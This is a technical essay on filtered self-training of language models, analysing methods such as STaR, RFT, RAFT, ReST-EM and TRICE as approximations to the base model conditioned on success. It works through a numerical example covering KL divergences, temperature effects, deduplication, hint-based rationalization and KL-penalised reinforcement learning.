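# Filtered self-training as conditioning a language model on success

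## Filtering a model's own answers and the distribution it aims at

Filtered self-training is a family of methods for improving a language model by sampling many answers from it, testing each one and training the model on those that pass. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) did this with Google's PaLM 2 models on competition mathematics and introductory programming problems. They sampled many solutions to each problem, kept those that passed a yes-or-no check, fine-tuned (further trained) the original model on them, and repeated the cycle a few times. Their models improved more than models fine-tuned on human-written solutions did.

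Each cycle of sampling, filtering and training is a round. A higher score after a round means that the model succeeds more often, but most problems have several acceptable answers, and the score doesn't show which of them the model now gives. On a simple account, filtering should give the model its previous distribution conditioned on success. This predicts that wrong answers disappear and right answers keep their relative proportions, which can be tested.

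### The base model, the test and the posterior

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability based on the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Here p0(y|x) is the probability that the base model (the model before any filtering) gives answer y to prompt x. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that fine-tuning makes most sense when one treats the model as a distribution over texts rather than as a device for finding the single best one.

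The success test is a rule v(x,y) that equals 1 when the answer passes and 0 when it fails. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses Lean, a program that checks formal mathematical proofs, as its test. For a chatbot that must never swear, the test could search for curse words. A test can be wrong, as when a faulty program passes its test cases. Everything below concerns passing the test, whether or not the test is good.

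Now suppose that a prompt has two correct answers. The base model gives answer A with probability 0.3, answer B with probability 0.1, and some wrong answer or other with probability 0.6. One sampled answer then passes with probability 0.4. This number is the pass rate, Z. Setting the wrong answers to zero leaves 0.3 and 0.1, which no longer add up to one, and dividing both by 0.4 gives 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. In general:

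`p*(y|x) = p0(y|x) · v(x,y) / Z(x)`, where Z(x) is the sum of p0(y|x) · v(x,y) over all answers y.

This is Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, the fact that the answer passed as the evidence, and the resulting distribution as the posterior. The evidence has probability 1 under any passing answer and 0 under any failing one, so conditioning on it doesn't change the relative odds of passing answers. The odds of A to B stay at 3 to 1. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, illustrate this with two sentences about where people first grew potatoes. If the base model makes the South American version 100 times as likely as the African one, and both sentences pass the test, the posterior keeps that ratio. They also prove that, of all distributions that produce only passing answers, the posterior is the closest to the base model.

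The same formula appears in *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), which aims to sample rare unwanted behaviour, such as profanity, so that researchers can study it before a model's release. "Success" there means the bad behaviour, but the mathematics is the same.

### Why the accepted samples are exact

We can sample from the posterior without calculating it by using rejection sampling. We draw an answer from the base model, keep it if it passes, and otherwise draw again. The accepted answers follow the posterior exactly. In the example, the first draw is A with probability 0.3. With probability 0.6 it fails, and we draw again with the same probabilities. The probability that the first accepted answer is A is therefore 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.6² × 0.3 + … = 0.3/(1 − 0.6) = 0.75. The same calculation gives 0.25 for B.

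Drawing a fixed number of answers and keeping all that pass works just as well. Out of 100 draws, one expects about 30 copies of A, 10 of B and 60 failures, and discarding the failures leaves the 3-to-1 ratio of A to B unchanged. This holds only if every accepted sample stays in the set, including repeats, and the answers are sampled from the model's own probabilities. Some common sampling settings cut off the less likely tokens, which distorts the distribution before the test is applied, so Kim and colleagues avoided them.

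Filtering takes a lot of computing time when passing answers are rare. Each accepted answer takes 1/Z draws on average, which is 2.5 in the example, but Xun and colleagues work with behaviours whose probability is as low as one in 100,000. Kim and colleagues tested for texts containing the word "amazing", and about 2,300 passed out of about a million short texts drawn from Gemma-2B, a small Google model. A developer who filters a model's answers to hard problems also needs many draws for each accepted answer, which is the main practical reason to train a model on accepted samples instead of filtering indefinitely. A trained model that matched the posterior would produce passing answers at the first attempt.

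### Measuring the distance

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far a trained model's distribution is from the posterior. KL(P || Q) is the average of ln(P(y)/Q(y)) over answers y drawn from P, measured in nats. It is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise.

The KL divergence of the posterior from the base model is ln(1/Z), where Z is the base model's probability of answering correctly. In the example, Z is 0.4, so conditioning multiplied the probabilities of A and B by 2.5, and the average log-ratio is ln 2.5, about 0.92 nats. The formula holds however many correct answers there are and however the base model spreads its probability over them. For a prompt that the base model gets right one time in a thousand, the divergence is 6.9 nats.

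KL is not symmetric, and the two directions pick up different faults. Forward KL is KL(posterior || model). It averages over answers from the posterior, so it grows large when the model gives too little probability to something that the posterior contains. Reverse KL is KL(model || posterior). It averages over the model's own answers and grows large when the model produces things that the posterior makes unlikely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the standard names "mode covering" for the first and "mode seeking" for the second, a mode being a region where a distribution has a lot of its probability. Here are some models that training might leave behind in the example:

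| Model after training | A | B | Wrong | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, unchanged | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.92 | infinite |
| Fewer errors, old ratio | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.22 | infinite |
| Posterior | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tilted towards A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Only A | 1 | 0 | 0 | infinite | 0.29 |
| Even split | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

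The model that gives only A misses a quarter of the posterior's probability, so its forward KL is infinite. Its reverse KL is only 0.29, because A is likely under the posterior and the model produces nothing else. Kruszewski and colleagues therefore blame reverse KL for the loss of variety that often follows reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward. But both divergences are zero only when the model matches the posterior, so minimising reverse KL does not in itself favour a loss of variety. The choice between them matters when the network cannot match the posterior, or when training stops before reaching it, because training follows a different route for each divergence.

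Two models in the table have nearly the same forward KL, although one still makes errors but has the odds of A to B exactly right, while the other makes no errors but has the odds badly wrong. Kim and colleagues separate these two faults by proving that forward KL equals the forward KL among passing answers plus ln(1/s), where s is the trained model's success rate. For the model that still makes errors, the first term is zero and the second is ln(1/0.8), or 0.22. For the model with the wrong odds, the first term is 0.23 and the second is zero.

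The full reverse KL of a trained model is infinite as long as any wrong answer is possible, because the posterior gives wrong answers a probability of exactly zero and ordinary fine-tuning never brings a network's output all the way to zero. Xun and colleagues therefore compute both forward and reverse KL over the passing answers only. They also cap how much any one answer can add to the forward KL, because otherwise a single missing answer would decide the whole score.

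### Two kinds of narrowing

Moving a model from the base distribution to the posterior makes its answers less varied. Even if all the wrong answers count as a single answer, two draws from the base model differ with probability 0.54, compared with 0.375 for two draws from the posterior. This narrowing is an expected result of removing wrong answers, so a loss of overall variety is not evidence against the conditioning account.

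Conditioning never changes the 3:1 ratio. A model is calibrated to the posterior when it gives accepted answers the same relative probabilities as the base model does, and drift is any departure from the posterior that builds up over rounds. The kind of drift that worries people most is mode collapse, where the model concentrates on a few accepted answers more than the posterior does. The tilted model is partway to mode collapse, which is complete in the model that gives only A.

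The success test offers no protection. As d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, point out, a yes-or-no reward is the same for the thousandth copy of a familiar answer as for one that the model has never given before. All four models in the table that make no errors have a perfect score. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains on a stream of fresh samples with an automatic check as the reward.)

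d'Aliberti and colleagues measure the probability that two answers differ given that both are correct. In the example, this is 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.375 for both the base model and the posterior, because the measure leaves out wrong answers. For the tilted model it drops to 0.095. On a fixed prompt, any fall in this number is therefore narrowing that conditioning cannot explain. An unchanged number does not show that the ratio of A to B is preserved, since a model that reversed the ratio and gave B three times as often as A would also score 0.375.

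The posterior is a distribution over whole texts, and two texts may give the same solution in different words. The probability of a solution is the sum of the probabilities of its wordings, so A and B can also stand for two methods, each with thousands of wordings. For their benchmark, d'Aliberti and colleagues chose problems where a program can identify the solution, such as graph colouring, so that a paraphrase is not counted as a different solution.

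The even split in the last row of the table is the most varied of the six among correct answers, but it is still not the posterior. Drift can increase variety as well as reduce it. The remedy that d'Aliberti and colleagues propose stores one example of each correct solution found and trains on the stored examples equally, which pulls the model towards an even split rather than the base model's proportions. A user may want that, but a method that produces an even split has not conditioned the model on success.

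### Why the ratio matters

Even if every accepted answer is good, there are practical reasons to care how often each one appears. Korbak and colleagues concede that for tasks such as translation there is a case for wanting only the single best output.

One reason to preserve rare methods is that they may be needed for later problems. Kruszewski and colleagues make this argument for formal proofs, where some of the harder theorems may require unusual derivations and a program can pick out the one valid proof among hundreds of attempts. In the example, the base model has a 57% chance of producing B at least once in eight draws. Conditioning raises this to 90% because the model no longer produces wrong answers, but for the tilted model the chance is only 34%. A model can therefore become perfectly accurate on a prompt and still be less likely to find B than the model it started from, which matters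 if some related problem can be solved only by the method behind B.

Another reason is that answer frequencies can indicate a model's uncertainty. If a model answers one way 70% of the time and another way 30% of the time, those frequencies roughly indicate its confidence, provided they match how often the answers are right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on four sets of questions. It found that, for nearly all the base models, answer frequencies matched how often the answers were right when the model answered directly. On mathematics, the match failed when the models reasoned step by step first, and training after the base stage could also break it.

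I would not rely heavily on this argument when the test checks correctness, because conditioning then destroys the information by design. In the example, it raises the base model's accuracy from 40% to 100%. The argument is much stronger when the test checks something else, such as the ban on swearing. Conditioning on that test leaves the odds between two polite answers to a factual question unchanged, so a model that drifts from those odds has changed its apparent confidence in the facts for no reason.

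The same is largely true of everything else the model learned in pretraining, the long first stage of training on a large body of text. The relative odds of passing answers reflect what the model learned in that stage about facts, style and sensible reasoning. Filtering provides no evidence against any of this, so it gives no reason to change those odds. Singh and colleagues had a practical version of this concern, and they restarted training from the base model in every round to limit drift. The base model's proportions aren't necessarily correct. They may reflect how often people wrote something more than how good it is, and a developer can reasonably want different ones. But the developer should then choose the new proportions deliberately rather than get them as a side effect of training.

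Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it, and either step can fail without the other. In filtered self-training, the target is clear, and the accepted samples from the base model are exact draws from it. But the developer trains a network for a limited time on a limited number of those draws, and may then use that network's output as the samples for the next round. Training on the filtered samples, once or many times, may therefore not produce the target posterior.

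## How the published algorithms differ from exact rejection sampling

Accepted samples are exact draws from the posterior only if the base model generates the answers from the original prompt, at its own probabilities, and every answer that passes a fixed yes-or-no test stays in the training set. Each of the algorithms below breaks at least one of these conditions, usually for a practical reason. We can work out from their written descriptions alone whether each choice raises or lowers the 3-to-1 ratio of A to B.

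### The algorithms step by step

Expert iteration, the oldest of these algorithms, learns from a tree search instead of sampling answers from a language model. Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber introduced it in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) and applied it to the board game Hex. The "expert" is the tree search, which explores many continuations of the game before choosing a move. The "apprentice" is a neural network that learns to imitate the expert's moves. The improved network then guides the next search, either by suggesting moves to explore or by quickly estimating how good a position is, and the cycle repeats. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classes this as approximate policy iteration, in which each round replaces the current way of playing with a better one. Nothing in the method preserves the proportions in which the first network chose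 among good moves.

Polu, Han and colleagues applied the scheme to language models in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022). Their 774-million-parameter model takes the current goal in a Lean proof and proposes the next step. A search builds these steps into whole proofs, and the model trains on the proofs that Lean accepts. The accepted proofs are correct, but they are not independent draws from the model because the search affects which ones are found. Singh and colleagues relate their method to expert iteration, with plain sampling in place of the search. The expert is then the model plus a test, and the scheme resembles rejection sampling.

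*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) starts with a large set of questions and answers and about ten worked examples. In each round, the model is prompted with the worked examples and writes a rationale (its step-by-step reasoning) and an answer for every question. The developers keep the rationales that end in the right answer. Where the model got a question wrong, they show it the right answer and ask for a rationale again. They then fine-tune the original model on everything they kept, and use the fine-tuned model to write the next round's rationales. They use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, so each question gets one attempt per round, plus one with the answer shown if the first was wrong.

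In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan and colleagues (2023) ran a single round of filtered self-training, which they called rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT). They first fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on human solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They then sampled 100 solutions to every training problem from each fine-tuned model. They threw out solutions with a wrong answer or faulty arithmetic, kept one solution for each distinct list of equations, and added the human solutions. They trained the original LLaMA model on the combined set.

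The next two methods use a graded score instead of a yes-or-no test. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) scored chatbot replies with a reward model, a network trained to predict which replies people prefer. In each round they sampled 8, 16 or 32 replies to each of 2,048 prompts, kept the highest-scoring reply to each prompt and fine-tuned the current model on those replies. They stopped when the score no longer rose, after 10 to 18 rounds. In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) trained on the samples that scored above a threshold. As Singh and colleagues describe it, ReST takes several training steps on each batch of samples and raises the threshold at each step. It also mixes human-written outputs into the data.

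Singh and colleagues call their simplified version ReST-EM. It drops the human-written outputs, uses a yes-or-no test and restarts training from the base model in every round. They sampled 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and 64 to each programming problem, and kept at most 10 correct ones per problem.

| Method | What produces the answers | Sampling temperature | Test | What enters the training set for each prompt | Restart from the base model each round? |
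|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sampler | Base model | 1, all tokens allowed | Pass or fail | Every answer that passes | Does not affect the target |
| Expert iteration (games) | Tree search guided by the latest network | Does not apply | None | The move that the search prefers | Varies |
| STaR | Latest model, with the answer as a hint after a failure | 0 (greedy) | Pass or fail | At most one rationale | Yes |
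| RFT | Model fine-tuned on human solutions | 0.7 | Pass or fail | One solution per list of equations, plus the human one | Only one round, trained from the base model |
| RAFT | Latest model | 0.7 to 1.0 | Best of 8, 16 or 32 | The highest-scoring reply | No |
| ReST | Latest model | Above 0 | Score above a rising threshold | Every sample above the threshold, plus human outputs | No |
| ReST-EM | Latest model | 0.7, top 40 tokens only | Pass or fail | At most 10 correct solutions | Yes |

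### Temperature

Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. At temperature T, the sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a lower temperature shifts probability towards the more likely tokens.

Suppose the choice between methods A and B comes down to a single token, and the base model's odds are 3 to 1 in favor of A. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 changes those odds to 3^(1/0.7), or about 4.8 to 1, and A's share of the accepted answers rises from 75% to 83%. Odds of 100 to 1 become about 720 to 1. The test cannot correct this, because both methods pass. Training then teaches the model the exaggerated odds, and another round at 0.7 exaggerates them again.

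Yuan and colleagues measured how temperature affected variety in their 33-billion-parameter model. At a temperature of 0.7, an average of 88.7 of its 100 solutions to a problem were correct, but they contained only 2.78 distinct lists of equations. At 1.0, 82.4 were correct and they contained 4.77 distinct lists. Singh and colleagues narrowed the range of solutions further by allowing only the 40 most likely tokens at each step, which excludes any solution that needs a less likely token.

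Greedy decoding is the limit of sampling as the temperature falls to zero. If A is the greedy answer, STaR's training set contains A and never B. If the greedy answer is wrong, the unaided attempt contributes nothing, even though 40% of ordinary samples would have passed. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that greedy decoding may bias which rationales the method explores.

STaR generates rationales with greedy decoding, which makes them less faithful to the exact posterior but gives some protection against a weak test. The test checks only the final answer, so a model that guesses on a five-option question passes a fifth of the time. When STaR sampled at temperature 0.5 or 0.7 as an alternative to showing the model the answer, the resulting models were consistently worse. The higher temperatures produced more rationales that reached the right answer through bad reasoning, and on addition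 problems the written working drifted into nonsense. The exact posterior under this test includes bad reasoning in whatever proportion the base model produces it, and STaR's base model, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, produced a lot.

### Thresholds and best-of-n

A threshold on a graded score is a yes-or-no test, so it doesn't change the relative probabilities of the replies that pass. Gulcehre and colleagues raised the threshold repeatedly, which conditions on a stricter event each time and excludes some replies that passed earlier. Singh and colleagues point out that when the score can only be 0 or 1, every threshold in between selects the same samples, so raising it has no effect.

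Best-of-n selection treats the ratios quite differently, even when scores differ only slightly. Suppose that A and B are both good answers and the base model produces A three times as often as B, but the reward model scores B slightly higher. With eight samples, B wins whenever it appears, which happens 57% of the time. A wins only when it appears and B doesn't, which happens 41% of the time, so selection returns B more often than A. If the reward model scores A slightly higher instead, A wins about 23 times as often as B. The outcome depends on which answer scores higher and hardly at all on the size of the difference.

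The grading causes the distortion. If A and B both score 1 and every wrong answer scores 0, the selected answer is an arbitrary one of the passing samples whenever any of the eight pass, and A and B are selected in the ratio 3 to 1. Discarding the 1.7% of cases in which all eight samples fail leaves exact draws from the posterior.

The goal of RAFT is to put all probability on the single highest-scoring reply, which is the solution Dong and colleagues give for their objective. They don't claim to approximate a posterior. Training falls short of the goal only because a finite number of samples rarely contains the best possible reply. To limit drift, Dong and colleagues offer an optional penalty that lowers a reply's score if the current model gives it more probability than the initial model did. They found that the penalty kept the model closer to its starting point but reduced the reward.

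### Removing duplicates and capping prompts

Out of 100 solutions per problem, Yuan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 53.3 correct ones, with only 5.25 distinct lists of equations among them. Keeping one solution per list therefore discarded about nine out of ten correct solutions, along with the information about how often the model used each method. In the running example, removing duplicates from 100 draws leaves one copy each of A and B, an even split.

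The ratio gets closer to 1 to 1 as the number of draws increases. An answer with probability p appears at least once in k draws with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a single draw, the chances for A and B are 30% and 10%, a ratio of 3 to 1. With eight draws they are 94% and 57%, or about 1.7 to 1, and with 100 draws both answers are almost certain to appear. Very rare answers keep some of their disadvantage. A method that the base model uses once in a thousand attempts appears in only about 10% of sets of 100 draws, so A's advantage over it falls from 300 to 1 to about 10 to 1.

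When two solutions share the same equations, the procedure keeps the one whose wording differs more from the solutions already selected, instead of choosing at random. This favours unusual phrasing. The procedure also treats 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 as different equations, so a problem with many additions gets more solutions counted as distinct than a problem without any. Adding the human solutions moves the target further from what the model itself would produce.

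Yuan and colleagues wanted variety and had no reason to preserve the proportions in which the model produced its solutions. They also ran a version that kept all the duplicates, with about 400,000 training examples instead of 47,000. Accuracy was similar, but that is little evidence about the effect on those proportions.

Unlike removing duplicates, capping the number of correct solutions per prompt preserves the average proportions of different solutions to the same problem. Singh and colleagues introduced their cap because easy problems would otherwise fill the training set. If one problem has a pass rate of 0.9 and another has a pass rate of 0.05, 32 samples from each yield about 29 and 1.6 correct solutions, a ratio of 18 to 1. A cap of 10 reduces this to about 6 to 1. If the correct solutions to a problem contain A and B in the ratio 3 to 1, ten picked at random from them will have the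 same ratio on average.

The posterior is a separate distribution for each prompt, so a network that could fit every prompt perfectly would learn the same distributions with or without the cap. In practice training is limited, and the cap shifts it towards harder problems. The cap can also reduce variety, because a smaller sample is more likely to miss a rare method. A method that makes up 5% of the correct solutions is absent from a sample of 29 about 23% of the time, and from a sample of ten about 60% of the time.

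### Restarting from the base model

Singh and colleagues derive ReST-EM from expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard statistical procedure that alternates between two steps. In this setting the first step conditions the latest model on success:

`q(y|x) ∝ p_latest(y|x) · v(x,y)`

The second step is ordinary fine-tuning on the accepted samples, which trains a model to minimise the forward KL divergence from q. The base model p0 serves as p_latest only in the first round. From the second round onwards, the training data are samples from the previous round's model, conditioned on success.

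Restarting from the original weights doesn't change this. Suppose the first round went wrong and left a model that gives only A, so the training set for the second round contains no B. The developer then trains the original weights, which give B a probability of 0.1, on that set. If training runs long enough, B disappears again.

With lighter training, some of the base model's 0.1 remains after each restart, whereas a method that keeps training the same weights reduces it further every round. A restart therefore slows the loss of B, but only fresh samples from the base model can bring B back into the data. Singh and colleagues tried drawing all their samples from the base model, with three times as many solutions in a single round, and the result scored slightly below three ordinary rounds.

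Restarting has other benefits. Zelikman and colleagues did it to avoid overfitting, and Singh and colleagues found that models which restarted did much better on a programming benchmark outside the training data than models which didn't. Zelikman and colleagues also observed that later rationales drifted much less from the first ones when the worked examples stayed in the prompt during sampling. Strictly speaking, the prior is then the base model's distribution given those examples, and the posterior has to be defined for the same prompt.

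### Showing the model the answer

A question that the model gets wrong provides no training signal, and Zelikman and colleagues found that the model eventually stopped solving new problems if nothing was done about this. Their remedy was rationalization, which shows the model the right answer. In one example, the question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, the prompt marks "grocery cart" as correct, and the model writes a rationale for that answer. The developers then delete the hint from the prompt and train the model as though it had written the rationale unaided. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the final model trained on rationales for 86.7% of the questions, and a tenth of those rationales came from hints. On GSM8K, the hints added almost nothing.

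Rationalization breaks the condition that answers come from the base model on the original prompt. It draws each rationale r from the model's distribution given the question x and the hint y, written h(r|x,y), whereas rejection sampling draws r from p0(r|x).

The distribution h describes what the model writes after reading a prompt with the answer marked. If the model responded to the hint exactly as Bayes' rule requires, h would equal the posterior, so the hint would allow direct sampling from it. Nothing in the model's training ensures this. People who know the answer argue differently from people who are looking for it, and a model trained on their writing may do the same.

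Suppose the hinted model writes A with probability 0.2, B with probability 0.7 and a failed attempt with probability 0.1. The accepted rationales then contain B and A in a ratio of 7 to 2, whereas the base model produces A three times as often as B. Importance weighting, a standard correction, multiplies each rationale's weight in training by p0(r|x)/h(r|x,y). This factor is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 for A and 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14, for B. Multiplying the sampling probabilities by these factors gives 0.3 and 0.1, which restores the 3-to-1 ratio. STaR applies no such weights. Zelikman and colleagues describe rationalization as an "off-policy" estimate, one that uses samples from a distribution other than the model's own, and leave the connection to later work.

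Singh and colleagues left rationalization out of ReST-EM after preliminary experiments in which it produced many more solutions that reached the correct answer by incorrect reasoning. Hints have remained useful where a step is known but the reasoning behind it isn't. For formal proofs, *Lean-STaR* (2024) shows a model each correct proof step and has it write the reasoning for that step. It then trains a model on this reasoning before starting expert iteration on proofs that the new model finds and Lean accepts.

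### Sampling the posterior with a Markov chain

In *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) tried to sample properly from the posterior over rationales. They first used importance weighting, with a second model (the guide) that was given the correct answer and trained alongside the main one. This failed in two ways. Shorter rationales tended to receive higher weights, so in some runs both models learned to write shorter and shorter rationales until they wrote nothing. With more careful settings, the guide learned to write what the main model would have written without seeing the answer, then add the correct answer at the end, whether or not the reasoning led to it.

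In one run, the text before the final answer differed from the main model's own distribution by about 0.61 nats, while the final answer differed by about 42.5. With a gap of 42.5 nats, the main model would typically give that answer after the same reasoning less than once in a billion billion attempts. Such a rationale passes the test but has almost no weight in the true posterior.

The method that they settled on, TRICE, uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of techniques that reach a target distribution by making repeated random changes to a stored sample. TRICE stores one rationale for each question and works as follows:

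1. Fill the memory with one rationale per question, usually written with the answer in view.
2. Pick a small batch of questions, and let the current model write a new rationale for each at temperature 1, without a hint.
3. If the new rationale gives the right answer, put it in the memory in place of the old one. Otherwise keep the old one.
4. Adjust the model to make the stored correct rationales more likely, and return to step 2.

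The replacement rule is a special case of the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which accepts a proposal with a probability that depends on how probable the new and old samples are under the target and proposal distributions. When the model itself generates the proposals and the test is yes or no, this acceptance probability is 1 for a correct rationale and 0 for an incorrect one.

In the running example, each visit to the question puts A in the memory with probability 0.3, puts B there with probability 0.1, and leaves the memory unchanged with probability 0.6. If a is the long-run fraction of the time that the memory holds A, then a = 0.3 + 0.6a, so a = 0.75, which is A's probability under the posterior. Rejection sampling gives the same result, but TRICE spreads the repeated attempts over the course of training and trains on the old rationale in the meantime.

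A second consequence is that once a hard question has a correct rationale in memory, it counts as much as any other question in every batch that includes it. Phan and colleagues show that STaR's objective instead weights each question in proportion to its pass rate, so the model can "give up" on questions it rarely solves.

TRICE can also learn from incorrect rationales. An optional correction subtracts a fraction of the update that the newest rationale would have caused, whether that rationale was right or wrong. The subtraction averages to zero, so it makes the updates less noisy without changing the target. When the newest rationale is wrong, the subtraction also makes that rationale less likely.

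TRICE still departs from the posterior of the base model. The model changes while the chain runs, so a stored rationale may come from an earlier version of the model. Phan and colleagues expect this bias to be small when the model changes slowly or usually succeeds. On a hard question, a rationale written with the answer in view can also stay in memory for a long time. If the pass rate is one in a thousand, replacing that rationale takes about a thousand visits to the question.

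More fundamentally, the target at each step is the current model conditioned on success, and the current model moves away from p0 during training. TRICE maximises the probability of a right answer, summed over all rationales. A model that gives only A achieves the maximum, as does a model with the 3-to-1 ratio. Phan and colleagues make the same point about STaR, noting that a model that had memorised one correct rationale per question would be a perfect solution by this measure.

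"Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference", which introduced TRICE, also found that STaR came close to settling on a single rationale for each question. STaR trains for many steps on a fixed set of rationales. By the end of its last round, the average loss on a whole rationale was below 0.06 on all 27 reasoning tasks and below 0.01 on 19 of them. A loss of 0.06 corresponds to a probability of about 94% that the model reproduces the stored rationale word for word, and a loss of 0.01 to 99%. Greedy decoding in the next round would then return the same text. TRICE draws new rationales throughout training, which gives it more chance to keep producing several different rationales for a question.

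Phan and colleagues' simplest comparison method may be the closest to the exact sampler. It draws four rationales per question from the current model at temperature 1 and trains on all the correct ones, so its accepted samples are exact draws from the posterior until the first update. It learned more slowly than TRICE with the same amount of compute, but finished ahead on GSM8K when both started from rationales the model had written itself.

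### Pipelines in 2025 and 2026

The basic loop is still in use, often inside a larger system. *Goedel-Prover* (2025) trains a theorem prover by expert iteration on proofs in Lean, adding the data gradually over the first few rounds. The problems include statements that language models translated from ordinary mathematical English, and another model judges whether each translation is faithful. This check filters prompts, so it affects which theorems the prover trains on but not the relative probabilities of two valid proofs of the same theorem.

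STaR is now used mainly as a point of comparison. *EpiCaR* (2026), which is about training models to detect their own errors, uses the full STaR loop, including rationalization, as its main iterative baseline. It describes STaR as an "accuracy-first" approach that often makes a model's confidence less reliable.

The name "rejection sampling" is also used for different procedures. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) describes a version of RFT in which a stronger teacher model, such as GPT-4, writes the solutions and the student trains on the correct ones. The accepted solutions follow the teacher's distribution conditioned on success, so even perfect training would give the student the teacher's ratio of A to B rather than preserve its own. This is therefore not filtered self-training in the sense used here.

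*ReST-RL* (2025), a method for training models to write code, filters partial solutions by reward and uses the selected ones as starting points, not as text to imitate. The model writes new continuations from them, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of the better continuations. This reinforcement learning step determines what happens to the ratio of A to B.

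## What theory says about one round of filtering

In an ideal round, without the shortcuts that published algorithms take, the network trains on unlimited exact samples from the posterior until it fits them perfectly, so the resulting model matches the posterior. We can then use theory to explain how the posterior differs from other distributions whose samples always pass the filter, and how it relates to the target of reinforcement learning.

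### The closest distribution that always passes

In the running example, the base model gives A with probability 0.3, B with probability 0.1 and wrong answers with probability 0.6. A model that gives only A always passes the test, and so does one that splits evenly between A and B. Kruszewski and colleagues single out the posterior because, of all distributions that always succeed, it has the smallest KL(p || p0). Kim and colleagues also proved this, and the proof takes only a few lines.

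Let p be any distribution that produces only passing answers. The definition of the posterior gives p0(y) = Z · p*(y) for every passing answer, so

`ln(p(y)/p0(y)) = ln(p(y)/p*(y)) + ln(1/Z)`

Averaging both sides over answers drawn from p gives

`KL(p || p0) = KL(p || p*) + ln(1/Z)`

The last term doesn't depend on p, and KL(p || p*) is zero only when p is the posterior, so the posterior is the unique minimizer. In the example, its KL divergence from the base model is 0.92 nats, compared with 1.06 for the even split and 1.20 for the model that gives only A.

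The result depends on the direction of the divergence. The opposite direction, KL(p0 || p), averages over the base model's answers, 60% of which are wrong, so it is infinite for every distribution that never produces a wrong answer and can't be used to rank those distributions. The theorem also assumes that staying close to the base model is desirable.

### What fine-tuning on accepted answers minimises

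Ordinary fine-tuning is maximum-likelihood training. It adjusts the network π to reduce the average of −ln π(y) over the training answers. With unlimited accepted samples, this is an average over the posterior, and we can split it into two parts:

`average of −ln π(y) over p* = H(p*) + KL(p* || π)`

H(p*) is the entropy of the posterior, which is the average of −ln p*(y). It equals 0.56 nats in the example and doesn't depend on the network, so reducing the loss reduces the forward KL by the same amount.

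Kruszewski and colleagues reach the same result starting from a method that samples from the model during training and weights each sample by p*(y)/π(y). If the samples come from the base model instead, this method reduces to filtered fine-tuning. Both versions minimise forward KL. The weighted version wastes fewer samples as the model improves, because more of its answers pass, and memorisation is less likely because it keeps drawing new samples. It needs an estimate of Z for each prompt, and Kruszewski and colleagues found no clear advantage in using 128 samples rather than four to estimate it.

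### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

With a yes-or-no reward, plain reinforcement learning maximises the success rate. Korbak and colleagues point out that if a single text has the highest reward, the best model under this objective produces only that text. When several answers pass, they tie for the highest reward, so every mixture of them is equally good under this objective.

A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. If s(π) is the success rate and β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty, the objective becomes

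`J(π) = s(π) − β · KL(π || p0)`

Korbak and colleagues show that the best possible model under this objective is the base model tilted towards high rewards:

`p_β(y) = p0(y) · exp(v(y)/β) / Z_β`

Here Z_β is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why this is the best model, take the logarithm of π(y)/p_β(y) and average it over answers from π:

`KL(π || p_β) = KL(π || p0) − s(π)/β + ln Z_β`

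Rearranging gives J(π) = β ln Z_β − β · KL(π || p_β). The term β ln Z_β does not depend on π, so maximising J is the same as minimising the reverse KL to the tilted base model p_β. This is variational inference, which approximates a distribution by finding the closest member of a family, here the distributions the network can represent.

The tilt multiplies the probability of every passing answer by exp(1/β) and then rescales. As β falls, this factor grows without limit and wrong answers lose their share of the probability. Kruszewski and colleagues prove that the tilted model tends to the posterior as β goes to zero. They also derive the exact distance between the two distributions, using total variation, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. The distance equals the probability that the tilted model still gives to wrong answers:

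`(1 − Z) / (1 − Z + Z · exp(1/β))`

Here are the tilted models for the running example, along with the probability of a wrong answer on a harder prompt that the base model gets right one time in a thousand:

| β | A | B | Wrong | Wrong on the harder prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.483 | 0.161 | 0.356 | 0.997 |
| 0.5 | 0.623 | 0.208 | 0.169 | 0.993 |
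| 0.2 | 0.742 | 0.247 | 0.010 | 0.871 |
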